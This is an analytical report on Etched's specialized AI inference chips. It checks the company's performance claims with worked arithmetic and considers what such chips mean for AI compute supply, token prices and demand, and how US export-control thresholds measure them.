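# Etched and specialized inference chips: effects on AI compute supply and governance

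## Specialized inference chips and what Etched has built

A specialized inference chip is a processor that runs trained AI models and does little else. Most AI work today runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), such as Nvidia's H100, which are programmable processors that can both train a model and run it. Training sets a model's parameters (also called weights), the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Inference is running the trained model to produce output from a prompt. A company trains a model once but pays for inference every time somebody uses it. A chip that gives up some of the GPU's flexibility might run inference more cheaply, and several companies are building such chips.

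Etched is a startup in San Jose, California, that makes specialized inference chips. Three Harvard dropouts, Gavin Uberti, Robert Wachen and Chris Zhu, founded it in 2022. In June 2024, *Etched is Making the Biggest Bet in AI* announced Sohu, a chip that would run only transformers, the neural network design behind most large language models. The company said one server with eight Sohu chips would replace 160 H100s. Etched shipped its first rack to a customer in July 2026, and the hardware in it follows a broader design than Sohu's.

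If specialized inference chips work as their makers promise, the world could run far more AI for the same money and electricity. Governments that try to steer AI by controlling the supply of Nvidia's GPUs would also have to track more suppliers and more kinds of chip.

### One chatbot request, step by step

Suppose a user pastes an article into a chatbot and asks for a short summary. Software cuts the text into tokens, units of roughly a short word or part of one. Say the prompt comes to 2,048 tokens and the answer to 128, and the model is Meta's Llama 3 70B, a transformer with 70 billion parameters. (Etched used this model and these lengths for its Sohu benchmark.)

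The work has two phases. In prefill, the model processes all 2,048 tokens of the prompt in parallel. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. Each step uses intermediate results, called keys and values, that the model has already computed for all earlier tokens. The server stores these results in the KV cache. For this model, with 16-bit numbers, the cache takes about a third of a megabyte per token, or 0.7 gigabytes for the whole request.

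The weights and the cache sit in HBM, large stacks of memory beside the processor. Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, has 141 gigabytes of HBM and can read from it at 4.8 terabytes per second, a rate called its memory bandwidth. SRAM, the memory on the processor itself, is much faster, but it takes up so much silicon that a GPU has only around a hundred megabytes of it.

Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so each token requires about 140 billion operations, or FLOP. Processing 2,048 tokens during prefill therefore takes 287 trillion FLOP, which an H200 running at its peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second finishes in 0.29 seconds. The chip also has to read the 140 gigabytes of weights once, but this takes only 0.03 seconds, so prefill speed is limited by arithmetic, which takes about ten times as long.

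Decode turns this around. One new token needs 0.14 milliseconds of arithmetic, but the chip still has to read all 140 gigabytes of weights to produce it, and that takes 29 milliseconds. The multipliers sit idle more than 99% of the time. The answer takes nearly four seconds, although it is a sixteenth as long as the prompt. (These sums ignore real-world losses, and an operator would normally spread the model over several chips, but the proportions are about right.)

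Operators reduce the waste by batching: the chip reads the weights once and uses them for many users' tokens. On the figures above, reading and arithmetic balance at about 200 tokens per read. Batching has limits, though. Users share the weights but each has a separate cache, and wafer, in *breaking down Etched's Sohu*, a technical newsletter's analysis of the chip, calculates that a thousand requests of this length carry 320 gigabytes of cache even with 8-bit numbers. Batching also makes each user wait longer. Raghuram and Wang (2026), in *How to Win the Largest Market in AI*, stress this cost for coding agents, which call a model over and over in tight loops. (They work at Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in Etched.)

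In 2024 Etched argued that memory bandwidth was no longer the bottleneck for a model like Llama 3. Its reasoning was that a server can mix the two phases, processing the 2,048 prompt tokens of one request together with one output token each for 127 others. Such a batch needs 304 trillion FLOP and, by Etched's count, 212 gigabytes of reading. On an H200 that is 0.31 seconds of arithmetic against 0.04 of reading, so arithmetic is indeed the limit. (Etched assumed 64 layers where the model has 80. Correcting this adds some 18 gigabytes and changes little.)

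The conclusion depends heavily on answers being short. If the answer were as long as the prompt, the same method would give 0.58 seconds of arithmetic and 0.46 seconds of reading, and the batch would need about two terabytes of cache, equal to the memory of about fifteen H200s. Smaller batches would fit in memory, but bandwidth would then become the limit again.

### Degrees of specialization

Raghuram and Wang describe a pattern in the history of computing in which a workload moves from general-purpose processors to specialized hardware once it becomes large and stable enough, as graphics and network switching did. Etched argued in 2024 that a custom chip project costs $50 million to $100 million, so a 1% improvement would pay for one if a model has $10 billion of inference spending. Designers disagree about how much of the workload to hardwire into the chip.

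The GPU is the least specialized of these chips. It runs almost any parallel program, from graphics to physics simulation, though Nvidia has added blocks called tensor cores that only multiply matrices. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), whose development began in the early 2010s, is more specialized. Its core is a systolic array, a grid of multiply-add circuits that pass numbers to their neighbors, so that one read from memory feeds many multiplications. TPUs both train and run many kinds of neural network, but Google did not design them for the other work GPUs do.

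Groq and Cerebras specialized the memory instead. Groq's first chip has 230 megabytes of SRAM and no HBM, while Cerebras makes a single chip from a whole silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of SRAM. Reading weights from SRAM removes most of the wait in decode, so one user gets an answer very quickly. The drawback is limited capacity. Llama 3 70B in 8-bit form takes up 70 gigabytes, so it needs more than 300 of those Groq chips or two Cerebras wafers, not counting the cache.

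Etched planned to build the transformer architecture into Sohu's circuits, so the chip could run only transformers. The weights would still load from memory, so an owner could replace Llama with another transformer. Google may be trying something similar. TNW's *Nvidia rival Etched doubles its value to $10.3B in seven months* (2026) mentions reports of a Google chip, Frozen v2, with the architecture of Google's Gemini models wired in.

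Taalas, a Canadian startup, specializes furthest by building a model's weights into the chip. Its first product contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, and running a different base model requires a different chip. The chip doesn't need to fetch weights from HBM at each decode step, although the KV cache still needs ordinary memory.

Etched often compared its plan to bitcoin mining, where custom chips replaced GPUs. According to wafer, the first of those chips were about 13 times faster than GPUs. But the function that bitcoin miners compute has not changed since 2001, while new attention schemes, number formats and internal routing are added to transformers every six to twelve months. These changes can cost a chip designer more if more of the design is fixed in hardware.

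### Sohu and the 3.3% argument

Etched acknowledged in 2024 that Sohu could not run the recommendation models behind Instagram ads, the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2, or older image generators. Giving up those models allowed Etched to remove most of the control logic, the circuitry that fetches instructions and determines which operation runs next, and use the space for multipliers. Etched claimed that Sohu's utilization, the share of peak arithmetic speed that a real workload uses, would exceed 90%, compared with about 30% for a GPU.

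The best public evidence of how the chip would do this is a set of three patent applications, which wafer summarized before any Etched chip had shipped. Companies often patent designs they never build, so the actual chip may not match the applications.

Etched's first application, from June 2023, divides the work in each transformer layer between two circuits that run in parallel. One circuit handles attention, which compares the current token with all earlier ones. It multiplies a query by the stored keys to get scores, uses a function called softmax to turn the scores into proportions that sum to one, and uses those proportions to take a weighted average of the stored values. The other circuit, a systolic array, handles the large matrix multiplications that make up most of the rest of the layer. These use the same weights for every token and need no data from earlier tokens.

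Each circuit has its own HBM, one for the weights and the other for the KV cache, so the two never compete for bandwidth as they do on a GPU. Separate circuits also address the problem of softmax interrupting the matrix work. On one Amazon AI chip, the matrix unit is about 40 times faster than the unit that handles softmax and sits idle while softmax runs, according to figures that wafer takes from the 2025 paper *SystolicAttention*.

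This arrangement has drawbacks. The two kinds of work happen one after the other for each token, so the chip must process several requests at once to keep both circuits busy. The fixed division of memory also suits some mixes of traffic better than others. For example, long conversations could fill the cache side while bandwidth on the weight side goes unused.

Of the other two applications, one describes tiling identical chips into a grid that acts as a single larger array. The other describes a compiler that recognizes standard transformer operations in ordinary model code, so that developers could train on GPUs and run the same code on Sohu.

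Etched's main public argument for specialization was a count of transistors. An H100 has 528 tensor cores with 512 multiply-add circuits each, or 270,336 circuits. Etched assumes 10,000 transistors per circuit, so the circuits use about 2.7 billion of the chip's 80 billion transistors. Etched puts the share at 3.3% and concludes that programmability takes up most of the rest.

The count of circuits is sound, since 270,336 of them, each doing two operations per clock cycle at about 1.83 billion cycles per second, give the 989 trillion FLOP per second that Nvidia advertises. The conclusion is much weaker, because any chip that multiplies large matrices needs caches and registers to hold the numbers, controllers for the HBM, and links to other chips. By wafer's figures, a full H100 die has about 130 megabytes of on-chip memory. At six transistors per bit, that memory takes more than 6 billion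 transistors, over twice as many as the multipliers use, and a transformer-only chip would need it too.

It is hard to say how much of the die a specialized chip could reclaim. wafer guesses 10–15%, but its breakdown overstates the size of the caches several times over, so the guess may be too low. Even 10%, or 8 billion transistors, would be enough to quadruple the number of multipliers. But this count doesn't account for whether the chip could supply four times as many multipliers with data and keep them cool.

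### From transformers to any model

Etched wrote in 2024 that its chips "will be useless" if transformers are replaced. Uberti put it more bluntly that June, saying, "If transformers go away, we'll die" (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

Two years later the company was selling something else, hardware that it called "architecture-agnostic" in a July 2026 press release (Etched, 2026). It said its clusters were running the Chinese model families DeepSeek and Qwen, as well as Mamba. Support for DeepSeek and Qwen is not very surprising, because their large models are mixture-of-experts transformers, which activate only a few of their many sub-networks for each token, and Etched had always said Sohu could handle variations on the transformer. Support for Mamba is a bigger change. Mamba is a state-space model, which replaces the growing KV cache with a fixed-size running summary, and in 2024 Etched had named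 state-space models among the designs that could make its chips worthless.

Wachen has told reporters that critics were wrong to think the systems run only a handful of models, as TNW reported. Etched's backers describe a change of plan. Hamid (2026), writing in *Etched* for the venture firm Kleiner Perkins, says the original thesis about transformers "expanded to inference more broadly". Etched's 2026 announcements do not use the name Sohu. No one outside the company has confirmed how well the new hardware runs Mamba. Forkast noted after the July funding round that the claim still lacked validation, and running a model is a much lower bar than running it faster or more cheaply than a GPU.

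The change also undercuts Etched's 2024 argument that a chip supporting all kinds of models could not do much better than Nvidia's 3.3%. Now that Etched sells such a chip, it has to base its claim to an advantage on something other than leaving out programmability. It offers two reasons, one for each phase of inference.

### Low voltage for prefill, pooled memory for decode

The first is low-voltage inference, which Etched described in *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026), the post with which it came out of stealth in June. When all of an AI chip's multipliers are busy, the chip draws so much power and gets so hot that it has to slow its clock. Etched says this often keeps sustained speed below half of the advertised peak. Adding multipliers to such a chip achieves little. Etched says it runs its multipliers at under half the voltage of most AI chips.

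The physics behind this is standard. The power that a circuit spends on switching is roughly

P = a × C × V² × f

where *a* is the share of transistors that switch in each cycle, *C* their capacitance, *V* the voltage and *f* the clock frequency. Halve the voltage and each switch takes a quarter of the energy. Transistors also switch more slowly at low voltage, so the clock has to come down. Suppose it halves as well. Each multiplier then does half the work on an eighth of the power, and a designer could run eight times as many on the original power budget, for four times the arithmetic.

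Eight times as many is not absurd, since on Etched's own count that would be only about 27% of an H100's transistors. The fourfold gain is a ceiling, however, because memory and data links do not get the same saving, and transistors leak some current even when they are not switching. Delivering the power is also harder, because the same wattage at half the voltage requires twice the current, and losses in the wiring grow with the square of the current. This fits the long list of parts Etched says it had to redesign, including voltage regulators and cold plates.

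(SiliconANGLE's *AI chip startup Etched more than doubles valuation to $10.3B* (2026) explains the technique differently, as a way to run at higher clock frequencies than a GPU. Etched does not claim this. It claims more arithmetic in the same space and no throttling.)

Etched says its chips sustain over 80% of peak FLOP on trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts models. It gives no figure for the peak, so buyers cannot yet use the percentage to work out how fast the chips are.

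More efficient arithmetic does little for decode, because memory access limits its speed. Etched addresses this limit with what it calls cluster-scale memory. Each chip has both HBM and SRAM, and a proprietary network joins the SRAM of many chips into one shared pool. This is meant to approach the decode speed of SRAM-only chips such as Groq's while keeping the capacity of HBM.

The scheme depends on the network, since data in another chip's SRAM is only useful if it arrives quickly. *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that some transfers take 700 milliseconds, compared with 4,000 on rival chips. The unit must be a mistake, because an H200 can read an entire 70-billion-parameter model from memory in about 30 milliseconds. Nanoseconds would be plausible. If the ratio is right, the link is nearly six times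 faster for some transfers, though it is unclear which.

### Deliveries, contracts and money

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made Etched's first chips on its N4P process and delivered them early in 2026. They worked on the first attempt, which is rare even for established chip companies. Raghuram and Wang say that Etched had them running in under two months, compared with an industry norm of six to nine.

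Etched delivered its first rack to Jane Street, a quantitative trading firm, in July. Etched (2026) announced the delivery on August 18, together with $700 million of new funding. Hamid writes that the rack already runs production workloads. Jane Street was more modest in its own statement, which also appears in Etched's *From Zero to One* (2026). The firm said it had tested the chip, was "pleased with the early results" and now had a rack running in its data center.

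Jane Street has a financial interest in Etched, since it led the August funding round. TNW's *Etched raises $700M at a $21B valuation led by Jane Street* notes that the firm was already a backer in June, as were three other trading firms, so the tests did not prompt its first investment. A trading firm has good reasons to want fast inference and the engineers to judge it, so Jane Street's decision to invest more after testing is some evidence that the hardware works. It is weak evidence of how the hardware compares with Nvidia's.

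The August round valued Etched at $21 billion, up from $10.3 billion in July and $5 billion the previous December. Etched says it has raised $1.9 billion in total and signed over $1 billion in customer contracts (Srivastava, 2026, *AI chip startup Etched valued at $21 billion in latest funding round*, Reuters). It gave the same contract figure in June, when it had named no customers and disclosed no terms, according to eWeek's *Etched’s AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments*. So far, Jane Street is the only customer it has named.

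Reuters' *AI chip startup Etched raises $300 million at $10.3 billion valuation* (2026) reports that Sequoia led the July round, with Andreessen Horowitz, Jane Street, Diffusion and the memory maker SK Hynix taking part. Etched's press release and Sequoia's *Partnering with Etched* list the same five investors. None of these sources lists Nvidia, which Etched hopes to rival, so Deutscher's claim that Nvidia backed the round is probably an error. SK Hynix stands out among the investors because Etched cannot do without HBM.

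Etched says it wants to reach "gigawatt scale". So far it has a 2-megawatt test data center at its headquarters, a 10-megawatt site nearby in Milpitas that it is still fitting out, and a factory in Taiwan. It is developing three generations of hardware in parallel. Sequoia says the first generation beats the alternatives at every balance of total output and speed per user, but it publishes no numbers. As of early December 2026, there seem to be no public reports of an independent benchmark or of any delivery after Jane Street's.

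## Effects on the cost, supply and use of AI

Etched has published no throughput figures for its 2026 racks, so the only performance claim outsiders can check in detail is its 2024 claim about Sohu. Etched said a server with eight Sohu chips would process over 500,000 tokens per second on its Llama 3 70B benchmark (2,048 input tokens and 128 output tokens), using 8-bit numbers. It based its claim that AI would become "20x faster and cheaper" on that figure, which it said matched the output of 160 H100s.

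### Checking the twentyfold claim

Processing 500,000 tokens per second at 140 billion FLOP per token takes 70 petaFLOP per second (a petaFLOP is a thousand trillion operations), or 8.75 petaFLOP per second for each of the eight chips. If Sohu reached the 90% utilization that Etched claimed, each chip's peak would need to be about 9.7 petaFLOP per second. That is nearly five times the H100's peak of about 2 petaFLOP per second with 8-bit numbers. The die might have room for that many multipliers. Heat looks like the harder problem, since Etched's 2024 announcement did not mention running the chip at low voltage, which would reduce heat.

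Etched's figure of 500,000 tokens per second must include input tokens. The server processes 2,176 tokens for each 128-token answer, or 17 for every output token. If the figure counted only output, each chip would need about 149 petaFLOP per second, some 75 times the H100's peak. If it counts both input and output, the server finishes about 230 requests and writes about 29,400 output tokens per second. Memory should be fast enough for this. If each Sohu reads 4.8 terabytes per second, as wafer estimates, a server with 300 requests in progress could supply data for about 66,000 output tokens per second.

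So the claim is possible on paper. The comparison with GPUs is less secure, because 160 H100s sharing 500,000 tokens per second would each be running at only 22% of their peak. The factor of twenty is therefore roughly five from a higher peak and four from higher utilization. (wafer gets to 18 by another route, multiplying three for extra silicon, three for utilization and two for running attention in parallel. But parallel running is one of the ways to raise utilization, so the last factor probably counts the same gain twice.)

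Better software can raise a GPU's utilization without any new chip. *Is a compute crunch coming?*, a May 2026 analysis by the research group Epoch AI, fitted a model of inference to 111 benchmark runs on Nvidia GPUs and estimated that the GPUs reached 65% of peak arithmetic speed. Those runs used a different AI model, so the figure may not apply exactly to Llama. If H100s did reach 65% on Llama, Sohu's advantage would shrink from twenty times to about seven times.

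### Long prompts

Much of today's AI traffic has longer prompts than the short ones in Etched's benchmark. An AI agent works through a task in many steps and sends its growing history back to the model at each step. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, compared with 1.4 trillion for humans. Most of the agents' input was text they had already processed.

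With 32,768 tokens of context, each Llama 3 70B request has a KV cache of about 5.4 gigabytes, based on wafer's figure of 160 kilobytes per token. The eight-chip server has 1,152 gigabytes of memory by wafer's count, and the weights take up 70 gigabytes, so about 200 requests fit at once. Each decode step reads nearly everything in memory, which takes about 30 milliseconds. The server could therefore produce at most about 6,700 output tokens per second, and would use only about 2% of its arithmetic capacity.

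Eight H200s have almost the same memory and the same estimated bandwidth, so their ceiling is also about 6,700. The 160 H100s that Etched said the server would replace could produce about 89,000, or 13 times as many. Etched never published Sohu's bandwidth, so it is uncertain. Another estimate, scaled down from Nvidia's B200, is nearly 6 terabytes per second per chip, which would raise the Sohu server's ceiling to about 8,400.

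Decode is only part of a request, though, and extra arithmetic capacity still helps with a long prompt that the server has not processed before. The table compares four workloads, assuming that Sohu delivers the full 70 petaFLOP, the H200s reach 65% of peak arithmetic, both read memory at full speed, and each server overlaps prefill with decode.

| Workload (Llama 3 70B, 8-bit) | Eight Sohu chips, output tokens per second | Eight H200s, output tokens per second | Ratio |
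| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,048 tokens in, 128 out | 29,400 | 4,300 | 6.8 |
| 32,768 in, 1,000 out, all of the prompt new | 6,700 | 1,650 | 4.1 |
| 32,768 in, 1,000 out, 80% of the prompt already cached | 6,700 | 6,200 | 1.1 |
| 32,768-token context, decode only | 6,700 | 6,700 | 1.0 |

The third row is probably closest to agent work. Epoch AI uses the same 80% figure when it estimates what software engineers' tokens cost. On these assumptions, Sohu would have almost no throughput advantage in that row.

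Newer models change the balance between arithmetic and memory bandwidth again. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, compresses its cache to about 35 kilobytes per token, less than a quarter of Llama 3's, but does more arithmetic as a result. Epoch AI calculates that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips serving it reaches its arithmetic limit before its bandwidth limit once it has about 870 simultaneous users with 8,000-token prompts, or 130 with 25,000-token prompts, assuming every prompt is new. A chip with high arithmetic capacity would suit such a model better than it suits Llama 3, unless caching removes most of the prefill.

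The analysis above applies to Etched's 2024 design. Its 2026 racks pool memory across chips and need a separate assessment. The potential gain may be large, because in Epoch AI's fitted model, GPUs use only about 30% of their advertised bandwidth. That figure includes time lost moving data between chips, which Etched says its network reduces. A rack that used all its bandwidth could produce about three times as many tokens from the same memory. Epoch AI warns that its fitted numbers also reflect several other effects, so threefold is a generous upper bound.

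A useful test of the racks would measure tokens per second, per watt and per dollar at a stated speed for each user, and would include long conversations with reused prompts. The research firm SemiAnalysis has started to test such workloads with a benchmark called AgentX. The firm notes that long conversations can fill the HBM and force operators to move parts of the cache to slower memory, which a single-turn benchmark with fixed lengths does not capture.

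### Wafers, memory, packaging and power

Even a very good chip adds little to the world's supply of AI if its maker cannot get the parts. A GPU needs four scarce inputs: advanced silicon wafers, on which TSMC makes the processors; high-bandwidth memory (HBM), supplied by a memory company; advanced packaging, which mounts the processor and memory stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring; and enough data center electricity to run the finished chip.

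Recent evidence suggests that memory is the tightest constraint on chip production. A March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), not processor dies, limited production in 2025. Li and Bye (2026) write in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that HBM was still the bottleneck in October, so they estimate future chip output from projected HBM shipments. Raghuram and Wang, who have invested in a company that markets its chips as power-efficient, write that data centers are "now gated by watts rather than dollars". The two views are compatible because HBM limits how many chips the industry can build, while electricity limits how many of them operators can run.

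Specialized chips economize on different inputs:

| Kind of chip | What it can save compared with a GPU | What it still needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sohu, 2024 design | HBM, packaging and power per token, when prompts are short or new | About as much HBM as an H200 for long-context decode |
| Etched's 2026 racks | Power for arithmetic; perhaps some HBM, if pooling wastes less bandwidth | HBM, packaging, and more multipliers for the same output |
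| SRAM-only chips (Groq, Cerebras) | All HBM, and the packaging that attaches it | Much more wafer area per model |
| Taalas | HBM for the weights | Memory for the cache, and new silicon for each new base model |

If HBM is the bottleneck, every stack that goes to Etched is one that Nvidia or Google cannot use. Total output rises only if Etched gets more tokens from each stack than they would. On Etched's 2024 benchmark, its eight-chip server would get about 11 times as many tokens per gigabyte of HBM as the H100s. In the decode-only case above, it would get no more per gigabyte than an H200 does.

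Running a chip at low voltage saves power but requires more silicon, because the clock is slower and the chip needs more multipliers for the same output. This is sensible if processor dies remain easier to get than electricity, but it saves little power in long-context decode.

SRAM-only chips avoid the HBM shortage but use far more wafers. A Cerebras wafer could hold about 60 H100-sized dies, so the two wafers needed for Llama 3 70B use as much silicon as about 120 GPUs. The same model fits on a single H200. Storing the caches of 200 users with 32,768 tokens each would take about 24 more wafers. These chips make the most sense for customers who will pay extra for speed.

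### How much output new chips could add

Suppose a share *f* of all spending on AI computing moves to chips that produce *k* times as many tokens per dollar. The remaining share, 1 − *f*, produces what it did before. Relative to the old total, output is

(1 − f) + f × k = 1 + f(k − 1)

If 5% of spending moves to chips that produce ten times as much output per dollar, total output is 1 + 0.05 × 9 = 1.45 times the old total, a gain of 45%. The gain is 15% with a fourfold advantage and 0.5% with the 1.1-fold advantage from the cached-prompt case. The result depends as much on the advantage, *k*, as on the share of spending that moves, *f*, and *k* varies with the workload.

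The formula assumes that buyers can get every chip they are willing to pay for. If HBM is the constraint, *f* should be the share of HBM that goes to the new chips, and *k* should be their tokens per gigabyte of HBM relative to a GPU's. The same substitution works if electricity is the constraint.

For Etched, *f* is still tiny. Li and Bye put spending on chips and data centers at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If the figure is $400 billion and Etched fulfills its $1 billion of contracts within a year, its share is 0.25%, and a tenfold advantage would add about 2% to world output. Etched's sites are also small. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, has an estimated 946 megawatts of computing equipment in Epoch's September 2026 ranking. Etched's test site has 2 megawatts, about one five-hundredth as much. A planned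 10-megawatt site would bring the total to 12 megawatts, which would match 120 megawatts of GPUs if Etched's chips produced ten times the tokens per watt.

The rest of the industry is also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

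Li reported in November, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, that capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6 times. Li's index also counts memory and communication between chips, both of which have improved a lot in newer chips. At that rate, the industry's capacity grows 45% in about three months. A startup's chips therefore have to beat the GPUs on sale when its racks arrive, and outperforming Nvidia's H100, which launched in 2022, is little evidence that they will.

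Google's TPU is a large-scale alternative to the GPU. Broadcom, which supplies TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, according to a November entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Even if each Etched chip did the work of 20 H100s, Etched would need to ship 100,000 chips in a quarter to supply as much computing power.

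### Chip costs and token prices

A cheaper chip does not automatically make tokens cheaper, because the operator also pays for buildings, electricity, networking, staff and idle time, and the model's seller adds a margin. In May 2026, for example, Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, while OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-5.5, 7.5 times as much. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's gross margin is about 50% and that Moonshot sells close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 cost about $15 per million output tokens to serve, less than four times as much as Kimi K2.6.

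If chips account for half of that $15 (an invented split) and a new chip does the same work for a tenth of the money, the cost of serving falls to $8.25, a cut of 45%. OpenAI could then lower its price, or keep charging $30 and raise its margin to about 72%. The chip maker could also keep most of the saving by charging more for its hardware. Etched has published no prices, so nobody except its customers can say how the saving would be divided.

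Epoch AI finds that the price of reaching a given AI performance milestone has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, depending on the milestone. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes the decline as faster than for any other transformative technology in history. Chips have not improved nearly that fast, so most of the decline must have other causes. Much of it comes from smaller models that match what only large ones could do a year or two earlier.

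Prices fall more slowly, or not at all, for customers who always want the best model. In May, Epoch AI expected tokens from large models to become more expensive, because it estimated that demand was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to serve a model of fixed size only 3.4-fold. Anthropic had already cut users' quotas at peak hours. When buyers want more tokens than the industry can produce, an operator with cheaper chips has little reason to cut prices.

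### Whether cheaper tokens increase use

Use of AI has risen enormously while prices have fallen. Google processed 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, which Raghuram and Wang put at roughly 300 times the figure two years earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Those figures include training, but the increase suggests that efficiency has not led AI companies to buy less hardware.

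Price is only one cause of the increase in use, since the models also became far more useful over the same period. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, was recently doubling about every month. Prices did not halve every month, so better agents and new habits must explain most of that increase.

Economists measure the effect of price alone with an elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is 0.5, a tenfold price cut roughly triples use, and total spending falls by two thirds. If it is 1.2, use rises about sixteenfold and spending increases by more than half. None of the figures above isolates the elasticity for AI, but there are reasons to expect it to be high. A person can read only so many chatbot answers in a day, but that doesn't limit how many tokens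 software can use. A model can reason for thousands of tokens before it answers, make several attempts at a problem and keep the best, or hand parts of a job to other agents. These methods become worthwhile for more tasks as tokens get cheaper.

Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Epoch AI also considers heavier use, based on reports that some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used tokens at that heavier rate, they would together need about 4 billion output tokens per second. At the end of 2025, the world's GB200 and GB300 chips running Kimi K2.6 could have generated about 20 billion output tokens per second with short prompts, but only about 500 million with prompts of 128,000 tokens.

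Li and Bye estimate that hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. They base this estimate on HBM shipments, so a new chip that uses HBM no more efficiently than a GPU would not raise it. A chip that generated twice as many tokens per HBM stack could run twice as many agents as the hardware it replaced. If demand continues to exceed supply, operators would probably use the extra capacity as soon as they had enough electricity to run it.

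## How US export controls measure these chips

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the export controls that largely determine how much of this new capacity Chinese companies can buy. Its rules define controlled chips by technical measurements, so an Etched chip needs a license for China on the same terms as an Nvidia chip. The rules also cover most advanced chips designed and made abroad, because the factories that make them depend on US technology.

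### Total processing performance

The main measurement is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, and each step counts as two operations. TPP is therefore the peak number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers. If a chip supports several number formats, the highest TPP counts. Multiplying by bit length keeps the formats roughly comparable. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both give a TPP of about 15,800.

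A related measurement, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the processor die in square millimeters. It stops a designer from escaping the rules by splitting one large chip into several small ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set these thresholds for data center chips:

| Control-list entry | TPP | Performance density |
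| --- | --- | --- |
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The bureau's two main chip rules of 2026 still rely on entry 3A090, and their summaries mention no change to these numbers. A companion entry, 4A090, covers computers that contain such chips, which matters for Etched because it sells whole racks.

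Companies have a history of designing chips around the thresholds. The original rule of October 2022 required a license only if a chip also had a fast link to other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower links. The 2023 rule dropped the link test, which brought the H800 under control. For its next China chip, the H20, Nvidia reduced arithmetic speed instead.

### Sohu, the H100 and the H20

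Etched's 2024 throughput claim implies that Sohu has a peak of about 9.7 petaFLOP per second with 8-bit numbers. Multiplying 9,700 trillion operations per second by the bit length of 8 gives a TPP of about 78,000, roughly sixteen times the 4,800 threshold. Even at 100% utilization, the claim would imply a TPP of 70,000. A Sohu that performed as advertised would have needed a license for export to China.

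The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. On a die the size of the H100's (814 square millimeters), that is a performance density of 2.9, just under the 3.2 threshold. Nvidia gave the chip 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, more than the H100 has.

The next table shows what this means for one user of Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights. It assumes peak speeds throughout, uses wafer's estimate of Sohu's bandwidth, and ignores the KV cache.

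| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | Time to process a 2,048-token prompt | Output tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 0.97 seconds | 57 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 3.35 | 0.14 seconds | 48 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 | 0.14 seconds | 69 |
| Sohu (implied) | 78,000 | 4.8 | 0.03 seconds | 69 |

Total processing performance (TPP) predicts prefill speed almost perfectly, but it predicts decode speed poorly because decode depends on memory bandwidth. Sohu's TPP is 33 times the H20's, yet Sohu generates text only about 20% faster for a single user. The H20 also decodes faster than the H100, with less than a sixth of the H100's TPP.

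A company could design a specialized chip around the thresholds in the same way. Suppose Etched had disabled 97% of Sohu's multipliers for the Chinese market. The chip's TPP would fall below 2,400, and its performance density would stay under 3.2 if the die were at least 750 square millimeters. Long-context decode uses only about 2% of Sohu's arithmetic capacity, so the reduced chip could still do that work at nearly full speed. Prefill would be more than thirty times slower, but a buyer could run it on other chips.

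Groq's first inference chip, however, exceeds the 4,800 TPP threshold, even though it takes more than 300 of them to hold the model that fits on one H20. Groq advertised 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the chip, which gives a TPP of 6,000.

### From the H20 to the H200

The US government closed the H20 gap in April 2025 without changing the thresholds. It told Nvidia that it would need a license to export to China the H20 or any other chip matching its memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth (the speed of a chip's links to other chips). Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion that quarter, mostly for H20 stock and purchase commitments. Such notices normally bind only the company that receives them, so a startup with a similar chip would not face the same requirement until it got its own letter or the bureau wrote a general rule.

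The government then reversed the policy. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant H20 licenses, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, in return for a 25% share.

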